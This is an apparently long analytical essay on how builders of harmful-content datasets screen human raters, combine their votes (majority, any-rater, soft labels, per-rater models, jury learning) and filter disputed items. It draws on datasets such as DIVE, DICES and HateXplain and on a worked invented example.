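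Each rater judged about 50 items on a five-point scale from "Not at all harmful" to "Completely harmful", once for themselves and once for other people. Five attention checks were mixed in. Each had an innocent prompt and image, such as "Photo of an Irish dog" with a picture of an Irish dog, so the expected answer was "Not at all harmful".

The team first marked 20 raters as low quality for submitting too few answers, either overall or on the attention checks. Software then flagged raters for any of five patterns:

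- accuracy below 1 on the attention checks, which presumably means any mistake
- a total time under 20 minutes, when the average was 37
- fewer than two written comments
- many answers that contradicted one another
- more than 35 "Not harmful" answers

When the software flagged a rater, reviewers checked the rater's work manually. They excused a mistake on an attention check if the rater had chosen "Unsure" or explained the answer in a comment. They counted it against the rater if answers were formulaic, if the stated reasons for harm made no sense, or if the rater spent less than 10 to 15 seconds on most items with an occasional long pause. Thoughtful comments could persuade reviewers to keep a flagged rater.

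Rastogi and colleagues recruited between 690 and 750 raters and used 637 in their main results. They don't state how many they excluded in total, but these figures put it between 53 and 113, or roughly 8 to 15%. The excluded raters' answers are still in the dataset, so anyone can test whether removing them changed which images count as harmful.

### When a check of attention is also a check of opinion

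An attention check tests only attention if every attentive person would give the expected answer, whatever they think about harm. DIVE's dog photo nearly meets this standard. If a dataset builder instead used "woman in maid outfit", a prompt from DIVE's main set, and expected the answer "Not at all harmful", the check would remove some attentive raters because they consider the image harmful.

Even with perfectly innocent pictures, checks that all expect the answer "Not at all harmful" would, on their own, remove careless raters who push the labels towards "harmful" and keep those who push them towards "harmless". Someone who always clicks "Completely harmful" fails every check, while someone who always clicks "Not at all harmful" passes them all. Someone who clicks at random among the five points of the scale has a one in five chance of passing each check, and a one in 3,125 chance of passing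 all five.

Rastogi and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for flagging raters with more than 35 "Not harmful" answers. But that flag depends heavily on a rater's opinion. Before DIVE, five raters trained in safety policy had judged each of the same 1,000 items, and by majority vote they called 24% unsafe. A DIVE rater who agreed with them and chose "Not harmful" for everything else would give that answer on about 38 of 50 items and be flagged. The comparison is rough because DIVE's five-point scale lets a rater call an image slightly harmful, while the trained raters could only choose "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Still, a lenient rater also has less to comment on and may need less time, so one honest opinion could trigger three flags.

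Manual review protects raters who sincerely find little harm from being removed, but it relied partly on comments that were mostly optional. A builder could reduce the risk to these raters by adding some checks whose obvious answer is "harmful". Anyone who pressed the same button throughout would then fail some of the checks, and the builder would have less need to count how often each rater found nothing wrong.

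### DICES and the raters it lost

Screening also removed raters from DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that provides much of the evidence on rater disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure how safety judgments vary between groups of people. In the conversations, people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For the smaller of the dataset's two parts, the team recruited 123 Americans across three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, who each rated all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe". The other part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States, each of whom rated only some of the conversations.

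The team removed 19 of the 123 raters and 13 of the 173. Aroyo and colleagues say that some, for example, had spent suspiciously little time and others had given every conversation the same label. To find rushed work, they calculated how often each rater spent less than a half, a third and a quarter of the median time per conversation, which was 120 seconds. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, who analysed the same data in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), list another warning sign, which is disagreeing with other raters unusually often. Some of the 19 may therefore have come under suspicion partly because of their opinions, though someone inspected each suspected rater's answers before removing the rater.

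In screening, the team removed 14 of 61 men (23%) and 5 of 62 women (8%). It removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters, 5 of 26 Asian raters, 3 of 16 multiracial raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. These numbers are too small to show that the screening was unfair, and the men may have been more careless. But the pool began with almost equal numbers of men and women and ended with 47 men and 57 women.

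The makeup of the rater pool matters when groups judge the same conversation differently. In one example from Homan and colleagues, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Among the raters who remained after screening, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe. In total, about 25 of the 48 did, a bare majority. If the screening had removed three more of the Black raters who called it unsafe, the count would have been 22 of 45, less than half.

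Most differences were smaller. Across both parts of DICES, Homan and colleagues found that neither race nor gender on its own clearly predicted safety ratings once they accounted for other traits. Combinations of race and gender mattered more, with South Asian women more likely than White raters to find problems and East Asian women less likely. The gaps in DIVE were also modest. When asked how harmful an image was to them personally, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

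DICES also illustrates the effect gold questions can have when their answers are open to dispute. A trust-and-safety expert labelled all 350 conversations, and the expert's label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In most of these cases the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". If the team had used the expert's labels as gold answers, a rater who always matched the crowd's majority would have scored 66% and failed an 80% pass mark. The raters who passed would have been those closest to the expert's stricter concept of harm. A builder who wants everyone to apply the expert's rule might welcome that result, but would have little basis for describing the labels as the public's view.

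### Agreement with other raters

The invented dataset of 1,000 posts shows how an agreement check affects attentive raters. Only A and B flag the 200 coded insults, so the majority label is "harmful" for the 100 open insults and "harmless" for the other 900 posts.

Suppose the builder requires raters to match the majority on at least 85% of posts. C, D and E match it on all 1,000. A and B match it on the 100 open insults and the 700 ordinary posts, which is 80%, so the builder removes both. The three remaining raters agree on every post, so kappa between any two of them is 1.0, and alpha for the dataset rises from 0.59 to 1.0.

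Before the screen, each coded insult had two votes out of five for "harmful", and afterward it has none out of three. A majority vote would have labeled these posts harmless either way, but the earlier votes showed a dispute, and someone reviewing the data could have asked whether the policy should mention coded insults. The remaining votes show no sign of a problem, and their perfect agreement looks like evidence of excellent work.

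The result also depends on which raters the builder hired. With three raters like A and two like C, the majority would have marked all 300 insults harmful. The same 85% rule would have removed the two lenient raters, and the coded insults would have become unanimously *harmful*. Prevalence would be 30% instead of 10% under the same policy.

If a sixth rater, F, joined the original five and clicked "harmless" on everything without reading, F would match the majority on 900 posts, or 90%, and pass the check that A and B fail. Using kappa instead of raw agreement would expose F, whose kappa with everyone else is 0. But it would still penalise A and B, whose average kappa with the other four honest raters is 0.56, compared with 0.71 for C, D and E.

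Fleisig and colleagues found a similar weakness in real data. They tested three ways of scoring raters on DICES and on a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, and removed the lowest scorers first. The first score was each rater's average kappa with the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also rewards agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that assumes every item has a true answer and estimates how often each rater gives it.

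On DICES, kappa and MACE separated rejected raters from accepted ones slightly better than removing nobody did, but only when they removed less than 10% of the pool, and they did best at 2 to 4%. On the survey, no method beat removing nobody. Once the researchers removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels drifted away from those of the raters the datasets' makers had accepted. Most rejected raters had scores similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, like F, and were less random than honest raters.

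This test is flawed because its "spammers" are people whom the original researchers judged to be spammers. But the agreement-based methods did poorly on DICES even though the flaw should have helped them there, since high disagreement was one of the signs that made the researchers suspect a rater.

Low agreement is also normal among experienced raters. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) had two pools of raters judge the same 50 comments. Alpha for toxicity was 0.40 among four people with a year's experience of subjective labelling and 0.27 among six people with at least five years' experience. Ten people are too few to show that experience lowers agreement, but a builder who treated a low score as proof of bad work would have rejected the more experienced pool.

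One possible fix is to compare raters with people who share their outlook. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, split 80/20 between two groups that disagreed on some of the items. Their model estimates a separate correct answer for each group, so it doesn't treat raters as careless merely for voting with the minority. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But the simulation matched the model's assumption that honest members of a group always agree, which isn't true of real people. The builder must also know or infer the groups, which may be hard if raters like A and B have nothing in common except how they read the policy.

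### Consistency with oneself

Another approach is to check whether a rater's labels are consistent with each other, without comparing them to other raters' labels. Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) do this with a language model in *ARTICLE*. They give the model ten comments with one rater's labels, "offensive" or "non-offensive", and have it predict that rater's labels on the rest. They score the predictions with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. If the score falls below a cut-off, they treat the rater as inconsistent and remove them.

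This test has the advantage that a rater in the minority can pass it. A and B flag every insult, open or coded, and nothing else, so a model that can recognize the coded insults should predict their labels as well as C's. All five honest raters would stay, and each coded insult would keep its two votes for "harmful".

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on two sets of social media comments whose raters had stated their political leaning. After removing the inconsistent raters, they merged the remaining labels within each political group and measured how well the model could predict the group's label. They did the same with raters chosen by CrowdTruth.

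| Dataset | Group | F1 with CrowdTruth | F1 with ARTICLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity Ratings | Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 |
| Toxicity Ratings | Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Toxicity Ratings | Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 |
| VOICED | Democrats | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| VOICED | Republicans | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| VOICED | Independents | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE scored higher for every group, but this is weaker evidence of better labels than it seems. The language model used to choose the raters was also the one tested, so removing raters whose labels it predicted poorly would tend to raise its score whether or not they were careless. At the cut-off used in the table, the method kept only about 70% of raters in the first dataset and 55% in the second, far below the share that Fleisig and colleagues' results would support keeping in agreement-based screens. It kept more than 80% of the comments.

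ARTICLE and CrowdTruth removed largely different people. Dutta and colleagues took the half of raters that each method scored lowest, and divided the number on both lists by the number on either. This overlap was 0.35 to 0.40 in the first dataset and 0.16 to 0.20 in the second, depending on the language model. Running ARTICLE with two different language models gave an overlap of at least 0.60. So the models mostly identify the same raters as hard to predict, but they could make the same mistakes, for instance about slang or dialect.

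A rater can also be hard to predict without being careless. One rater whom the method rejected had marked one comment opposing government control of abortion as offensive and another as not offensive, which Dutta and colleagues treat as a contradiction. But the first comment also called the protests over abortion "ridiculous", while the second insulted religious conservatives. A supporter of abortion rights could consistently take offence at the first and not the second. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell a justified disagreement from a real inconsistency. Honest raters can also be inconsistent. Abercrombie and colleagues found that raters who had passed every attention check repeated their own earlier labels only about three-quarters of the time.

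The opposite error is to trust someone because they are consistent. F always clicks "harmless" and never contradicts themselves, so a builder would need a separate check for fixed answers. A careful rater can also apply the wrong rule every time, like the DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply. Anyone who did this throughout would be easy to predict and would pass a consistency check, even though they were answering a different question from the one in the policy.

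A written reason can expose that kind of mistake. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had raters justify each choice in their own words during training, alongside the attention tests. If A wrote "this word stands in for a slur", the dataset's builders could see that A had read the post and understood the code, and that the policy needed attention.

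## Combining several raters' votes into one label

Raters who pass the screening still disagree, so the builder needs a rule for turning their votes into one label. The same votes can result in three times as many items labeled harmful under one rule as under another.

### The common rules

Before any screening, all five raters flag the 100 open insults in the invented dataset of 1,000 posts, but only A and B flag the 200 coded insults.

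Majority vote gives each post the label that most of its raters chose. An any-rater rule labels a post harmful if at least one rater does, which suits a builder who worries more about missed harm than about false alarms. With a cut-off, the builder averages the votes or scores and labels a post harmful if the average reaches a chosen value. A soft label records the share of raters who voted "harmful" instead of a final yes-or-no decision.

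| Rule | Open insults | Coded insults | Everything else | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | harmful | harmless | harmless | 10% |
| Any rater | harmful | harmful | harmless | 30% |
| Cut-off at 40% of votes | harmful | harmful | harmless | 30% |
| Soft label | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 18% (average) |

The 18% is the 900 harmful votes divided by all 5,000.

The choice of rule also matters in real data. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether the comments were sexist. If a comment counts as sexist only when all three raters say yes, 24.3% of the comments qualify. The share rises to 42.3% if two votes are enough and 58.4% if one is. Every rater had scored above 95% on gold questions, so carelessness probably explains little of this difference.

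An any-rater rule also counts every rater's mistakes. If each of five raters wrongly flags a random 2% of ordinary posts, at least one rater will flag 1 − 0.98⁵ of them, or 9.6%. About 67 of the 700 ordinary posts would be labeled harmful. With ten raters the share would be 18%, so a builder who hires more raters to improve quality also gets a broader definition of harm. Majority vote would mislabel almost none of these posts, because at least three of the five raters would have to make a mistake on the same one.

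Averaging scores gives extra weight to strong reactions. Suppose five raters score a comment 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the builder calls any average of 1 or more toxic. This comment counts as toxic even though three of the five raters scored it as not toxic.

In most large datasets, different people label different posts. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority vote can then give opposite labels to two sentences with the same offensive phrase. Suppose 40% of a large pool of raters share A and B's view of coded insults, and each post goes to three raters chosen at random. The probability that at least two of the three share that view is 3(0.4²)(0.6) + 0.4³, or 0.352. Majority vote would therefore label about 70 of the 200 coded insults "harmful" and the other 130 "harmless", although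 the posts are all of the same kind.

### What each rule teaches a classifier

During training, a classifier usually pays a penalty called cross-entropy. If a post has the label s (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless, or a share in between) and the classifier gives it probability q of being harmful, the penalty is

−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals s. A classifier that can recognise coded insults will therefore give them a probability near 0 if trained on majority labels, near 1 if trained on any-rater labels and near 0.4 if trained on soft labels.

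Most systems flag a post when its probability reaches 0.5, and at that threshold both the soft-label and majority-vote classifiers miss every coded insult. With the soft-label classifier, the builder can lower the threshold to 0.3 and catch the coded insults without flagging ordinary posts. The majority-vote classifier gives both kinds of post the same low probability, so no threshold separates them.

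A vote share is also an estimate of how a wider pool of raters would split. Two harmful votes out of five might come from a pool that splits 40 to 60, or from one that splits evenly. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* allows for this when it scores classifiers, by replacing the share k/N with (k + 1)/(N + 2), where k is the number of harmful votes and N is the total. Each coded insult then has a share of 3/7 (0.43). If a classifier flags all 200 insults, the flags count as about 86 expected hits and 114 expected false alarms. Under majority labels, all 200 would count as false alarms.

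### Disputed posts in HateXplain

HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority label became the official one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines the individual votes. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts and on 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of those 950 (42.6%), they split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

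Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. The first learned from majority labels and the second from soft labels. The third was a per-rater model with a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged its predictions across raters.

| Measure | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
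| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive splits | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority "hateful" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

All three models scored 69% overall, which hides the gap between posts raters agreed on and posts they disputed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority vote presents a judgment call as a fact, that models trained on the resulting labels learn the same false certainty, and that changing the training method can't fix this. They recommend changing how raters label, for instance by replacing "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale from 1 to 5.

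### How far the argument holds

The accuracy figures compare each model with the majority label, and on a disputed post that label is itself unreliable. Imagine a pool of raters who would split 60 to 40 between two labels, from which three people vote independently. If the three split 2–1, the chance that their majority matches the pool's is

3(0.6²)(0.4) / [3(0.6²)(0.4) + 3(0.4²)(0.6)] = 0.6

A model that always gave the pool's preferred answer would thus score only 60% on such posts, about what the majority-label and soft-label models scored on disputed posts. If the pool split 80 to 20, it would score 80%. Three votes per post are too few to show which split is closer to the truth, so nobody can say how much of the 22-point gap is due to the models. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in its own cyberbullying data and calls the link between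 disagreement and error "partly mechanical" for this reason.

Unreliable labels can't fully explain the results in the table, though. All three models were tested on the same posts and labels, yet accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts fell from 45.4% to 24.5% with the per-rater model. Averaging 106 raters' predicted labels evidently made the model much less likely to label these posts offensive.

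Muhumuza and colleagues also report a chi-square test of whether disagreement rates differed between classes by more than chance would produce. Raters disagreed on 372 of 548 offensive posts (67.9%), 300 of 594 hateful posts (50.5%) and 278 of 782 normal posts (35.5%), a very clear difference (χ² = 135.2, p < 0.0001). The paper cites this result as evidence that disagreement concentrates at the line between hateful and offensive, but the test only compared the rate within each class. Offensive is the middle category and borders both of the others, so its rate could be high even if raters found it no harder to separate offensive from hateful than from normal.

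A rough calculation supports their claim better than the test does. If the class totals reflect how common each label is, and raters chose labels at random in those proportions, about a quarter of the 2–1 splits would be between "hateful" and "offensive". The actual share was 42.6%.

Those class totals add up to 1,924 posts, but the study gives its test set size as 1,892. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* lists 1,924 test posts, and the overall accuracies also fit that number better, so 1,892 is probably a slip that doesn't affect the conclusions. The card's three splits total 19,229 posts. They leave out another 919 that had no majority label because each of the three raters chose a different one.

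Much of this disagreement would disappear for a classifier that only separates harmful from harmless. *HateXplain* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, merges hateful and offensive posts into one "toxic" class for its tests of bias. After the merger, the raters of the 405 posts agree unanimously, and each of the 919 leftover posts has a 2–1 majority for "toxic". The remaining 545 disputed test posts each have at least one vote for "normal", so their raters disagree about whether the post is harmful at all.

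To test whether the raters on the 405 posts were applying different thresholds or being careless, Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs who chose different labels and compared the words each rater had highlighted as justification. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 for 73.1% of these pairs and at least 0.5 for 58.2%, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. It averaged 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference well within chance. The researchers argue that raters who had misread a post would not have highlighted the same words.

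This argument is weakened because *HateXplain* collected the highlights after the vote, to justify the post's final class, and sometimes from people who had not voted. Two people asked to explain why a post is hateful will often both pick the slur, regardless of how each would have labeled the post.

Other evidence suggests that plain errors are common in the dataset. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 posts on which a model had contradicted the official label, and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some posts marked "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. The reviewers had their own thresholds and looked only at posts where the model disagreed, so their figure isn't an error rate for the whole dataset. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that with three votes per post they can't tell a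 different threshold from a mistake.

The study compares the model's confidence only on posts it gets wrong, so it doesn't show whether low confidence can help a moderator spot errors. For that, the model must be more confident when it is correct. Averaging the outputs of 106 raters tends to pull probabilities away from the extremes on every post, including those the model gets right.

### Newer tests of soft labels

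Bisharat and colleagues used Instagram comments that five raters had each graded as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. They studied 9,553 comments that most raters considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common grade. All five raters gave the same grade to only 4.1% of these comments.

The team trained 11 models and scored them in two ways. On the usual test of matching the majority label, the best five scored about the same, from 0.68 to 0.70 out of 1. The second test used the Brier score to measure how closely the models reproduced the vote shares. This score adds up the squared differences between predicted and actual shares, so 0 is a perfect match. A model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.294, while an otherwise identical model trained on soft labels had a score of 0.155. A builder who looked only at the first test would have had little reason to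 prefer either model.

Most of that improvement did not require soft-label training. Models trained on majority labels are overconfident, and a standard correction called temperature scaling divides their raw scores by a single number to make the probabilities less extreme. This lowered the Brier score to 0.182, and a correction with 12 adjustable numbers, fitted to the vote shares, lowered it to 0.144. Soft-label training with the same correction reached 0.137. Because the five votes are a sample of opinion, even a model that predicted exactly how the whole pool of raters would split would score about 0.069. The three methods closed 50%, 67% and 70% of the gap between the uncorrected majority-label score and that limit. On two other datasets, about irony and abuse, temperature scaling again accounted for most of the improvement, and the more elaborate correction added nothing.

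No later adjustment to a majority-vote classifier could recover A and B's view of the coded insults, because they are outvoted on every one and the majority labels contain no trace of that view. In real data, though, different panels often label similar posts differently. A model trained on those mixed labels can learn that such posts are doubtful, and recalibration can bring out that doubt.

The small difference that remained after correction still affected decisions. The majority-trained and soft-label models assigned different grades to 19% of comments, mostly disagreeing between mild and moderate. The majority-trained model labeled 4.4% of comments severe, and the soft-label model labeled 3.5% severe.

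Soft labels can move a model's predictions away from the raters' votes on clear cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the same three training methods as Muhumuza and colleagues, using two Arabic language models on four test sets. The methods performed about equally well against majority labels. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the vote shares on disputed comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six, mostly because the models had learned to make less confident predictions overall. Bisharat and colleagues likewise found that their models reproduced the votes worst when all five raters agreed.

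Neither team found that a model trained this way could reliably tell a moderator which posts people would dispute. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of Bazaid and Zubiaga's models scored 0.672 at picking out disputed comments, compared with about 0.6 for a simple word-counting method. Bisharat and colleagues' result was 0.54.

### Modelling each rater separately

A soft label of 0.4 doesn't record which raters made up the 40%. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by training a model to predict each rater's vote. Their main design shares one language model among all raters and adds a small output layer for each. When a rater has labelled a post, training uses the error in that rater's predicted vote to adjust both the rater's layer and the shared model. The method therefore works even though each rater has labelled only a fraction of the posts,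 but the dataset must record who cast each vote.

The team tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had judged for hate speech, and on Reddit posts labelled for six emotions. On all seven tasks, the model predicted majority labels as well as or better than a model trained on those labels. The spread of its predicted votes also matched disagreement among the raters more closely than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

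Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the predicted votes to produce a final answer. This brings back the majority rule they had avoided during training, so raters like A and B are outvoted again. However, a builder could now apply a different rule without collecting new labels.

Later results are less encouraging for disputed posts. The per-rater model did worst on them in HateXplain, and in Bazaid and Zubiaga's tests the separate outputs tended to match, so the models missed many of the real disputes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scores predictions of vote shares and of individual votes as separate tasks. Ignatev, Li and colleagues entered large language models that were given examples of a rater's earlier labels (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). The models predicted individual votes well, and combining those predictions gave competitive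 soft labels.

### Jury learning

Predicted votes also let a builder decide whose votes should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the builder fills a 12-seat jury by specifying traits, for example six women and six men, or four people who identify as Black. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would score a comment, and averages the 12 scores. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

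The jury learning model used 107,620 comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five raters from a pool of 17,280. Its predictions of individual raters' scores were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling individual raters. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

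Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate communities on Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and on average they reversed the ordinary classifier's decisions on 13.6% of comments. Raters had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest. But the comparison changed the model as well as the jury, and the new model predicted average scores better even with the original raters, so some of the reversals may come from the new model rather than the moderators' choices.

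More recent systems have made modest progress. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, used the same dataset and gave their models each rater's demographics, past ratings and survey answers, but only matched the error of 0.61. When they replaced the real demographics with guesses based largely on the survey, the error rose to 0.66 in their best model and hardly changed in the other three. Builders may therefore not need to ask raters about race or gender, but this also means that harmless-looking survey answers can reveal them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a model that clearly outperformed jury learning on a safety dataset whose raters often disagreed, and performed about as well on toxicity and politeness.

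None of these systems can determine which jury is right. Suppose the builder of the 1,000-post dataset fills five of the 12 seats with raters like A and seven with raters like C, roughly as in the original pool. The coded insults get five votes and count as harmless. If two of the seats held by raters like C go to raters like A instead, the insults get seven votes and count as harmful. Jury learning can search for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, so it could show the builder that the labels of 200 posts depend on two seats. The builder would still need a reason beyond the votes to prefer one jury to the other.

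Jury learning lets other people see the choice of jurors and object to it. Under majority vote, the balance of the jury depends on who happened to sign up for the work, whereas jury learning requires someone to write it down, and Gordon and colleagues urge organisations to publish it. They claim that the procedure is fairer, but they don't guarantee fair results. They note that a builder who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use its jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

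If A and B share no recorded trait, the builder also can't ask for more people like them and has to pick each one individually. Jurors chosen for their outlook tend to follow their own opinions instead of the written policy, which is a further problem for a company that wants every rater to apply that policy.

Keeping vote shares doesn't settle whose view counts either. Bisharat and colleagues tested this on the irony dataset, where men and women reached different majority verdicts on 26% of items. Training on soft labels improved the match with both groups' votes, but the model still fitted women's votes worse than men's by the same margin. A single model gives one set of shares per item, so it can't represent two groups that see the item differently.

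### What the votes leave out

All of these methods assume that the raters were answering the same question. Wang, Díaz and colleagues tested that assumption in *Just a Strange Pic* by reading 5,372 comments that raters had left on AI-generated images, apparently the ones in DIVE. The raters scored each image and could also tick reasons for harm, such as bias, violence or sexual content.

Many comments didn't fit those options. The instructions told raters to focus on the image, but some judged the text prompt that produced it, or judged the two separately. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others reacted to technical flaws. One rater dismissed a distorted face as harmless, while another took a distorted face in a different image as a sign of pain. Words for fear appeared 233 times. Violent images drew the largest share of them, followed by images that raters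 had marked as not harmful.

Raters also rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated the images 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, and women rated them 0.98 and 1.21. If the only question on a form is "Is this harmful?", each rater has to decide which kind of harm to report. Two groups' votes could then differ partly because they read the question differently.

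The comments are an uneven sample, since a third of the raters wrote none and 14% wrote more than 20 each. They still show that a share of 0.4 can have several meanings. Two of five raters may have found the image harmful, or two may have objected only to the prompt. A builder who wants to tell these cases apart has to ask raters about the prompt and the image separately, because no rule for combining the votes can separate them afterwards.

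## Dropping items on which raters disagree

A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote give a post the same majority label, but many dataset builders trust only the second. An agreement filter removes items below a set level of agreement. The strictest version keeps only unanimous items, while milder ones drop 3–2 splits or items with no majority. Guellil and colleagues' Algerian dataset, which Bazaid and Zubiaga list among earlier work on sexist comments, includes only comments on which all three raters agreed.

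Some builders now apply such filters to the votes of language models. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes using several language models to classify texts as safe or unsafe when preparing training data for a guard model. The builders drop a text if the models reach no majority, or if they contradict its original label with high confidence. They also drop a text originally labelled unsafe if the models don't classify it as unsafe, apparently regardless of the models' confidence. The filter therefore removes texts labelled unsafe more readily than texts labelled safe, which would tend to narrow what counts as harm in the data.

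### The case for an agreement filter

The main argument for dropping these items is that split votes make unreliable labels. If a large pool of raters is divided 60 to 40 over a post and five of them all agree, the chance that their label matches the pool's majority is 0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), or 88%. If they split 3–2, the chance is only 60%, the same as for the 2–1 splits discussed earlier. A classifier trained on many split votes learns from labels that another five raters might have reversed.

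Some early experiments supported this reasoning. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found in 2014 that hard cases in the training data made a classifier worse at easy ones, as *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) recounts. In 2015, Jamison and Gurevych found that removing low-agreement items improved classifiers on four of five language tasks.

A filter can also save money, if a few hundred clear examples train a classifier as well as a few thousand that are a mix of clear and disputed ones. It makes a benchmark easier to interpret too, because a classifier's "wrong" answer reveals little about its quality when raters can't agree on the right one.

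### What a unanimity filter removes

To study these questions, Leonardelli and colleagues collected 400,000 English tweets from 2020 about COVID-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Hard cases are rare in a random sample, so the team ran five classifiers on every tweet. They then chose equal numbers of tweets with 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits for the dataset.

Five American raters judged each chosen tweet as offensive or not offensive. Every group of five tweets included a gold question, a tweet on which three linguists had all agreed. The team discarded a rater's answers for a group if the rater got its gold question wrong, and all answers from any rater who scored below 70% on the gold questions overall. This left 10,753 tweets with five votes each.

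| Votes for "offensive" | Tweets | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 866 | offensive |
| 4 of 5 | 1,113 | offensive |
| 3 of 5 | 1,389 | offensive |
| 2 of 5 | 1,673 | not offensive |
| 1 of 5 | 2,043 | not offensive |
| 0 of 5 | 3,669 | not offensive |

A unanimity filter would keep 866 of the 3,368 majority-offensive tweets (26%) and 3,669 of the 7,385 others (50%), so the two chances of being kept in the earlier formula for removed items are unequal. The share of offensive tweets in the dataset would fall from 31% to 19%. If only the tweets with 3–2 splits were dropped, the share would fall to 26%.

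The same calculation is possible for three other sets of votes. The first is Leonardelli and colleagues' estimate of how people would have voted on all 400,000 tweets, which corrects for their deliberate choice of hard cases. The second is a sample they relabelled from OffensEval, a competition for offensive-language classifiers. The third is Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset of Arabic comments, which had three raters per comment.

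| Texts | Harmful share before | Harmful share after | Harmful texts kept | Other texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled tweets | 31% | 19% | 26% | 50% |
| All 400,000 tweets (estimate) | 11% | 5% | 30% | 74% |
| OffensEval sample | 25% | 15% | 45% | 86% |
| Arabic comments | 42% | 37% | 57% | 72% |

In all four, the filter removes a larger share of harmful texts than of harmless ones. A likely reason is that much harmless text is obviously harmless, while offensive text often depends on tone, context or the reader's view of the target. Among ordinary tweets that a majority of raters would call offensive, an estimated 70% would have at least one rater who disagreed.

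When a scale has more than two categories, dropping disputed items shrinks the middle most. In the HateXplain test set, only 176 of the 548 posts in the middle category, "offensive", had unanimous votes. Keeping only unanimous posts would cut that category's share of the test set from 28% to 18% and leave the "hateful" share at about 30%.

Reweighting can restore the original share of harm, but it can't restore kinds of text that have almost disappeared. Leonardelli and colleagues found that tweets on which raters split 3–2 often lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular, or asked rhetorical questions, such as whether a police officer would have treated George Floyd the same way if Floyd had been white.

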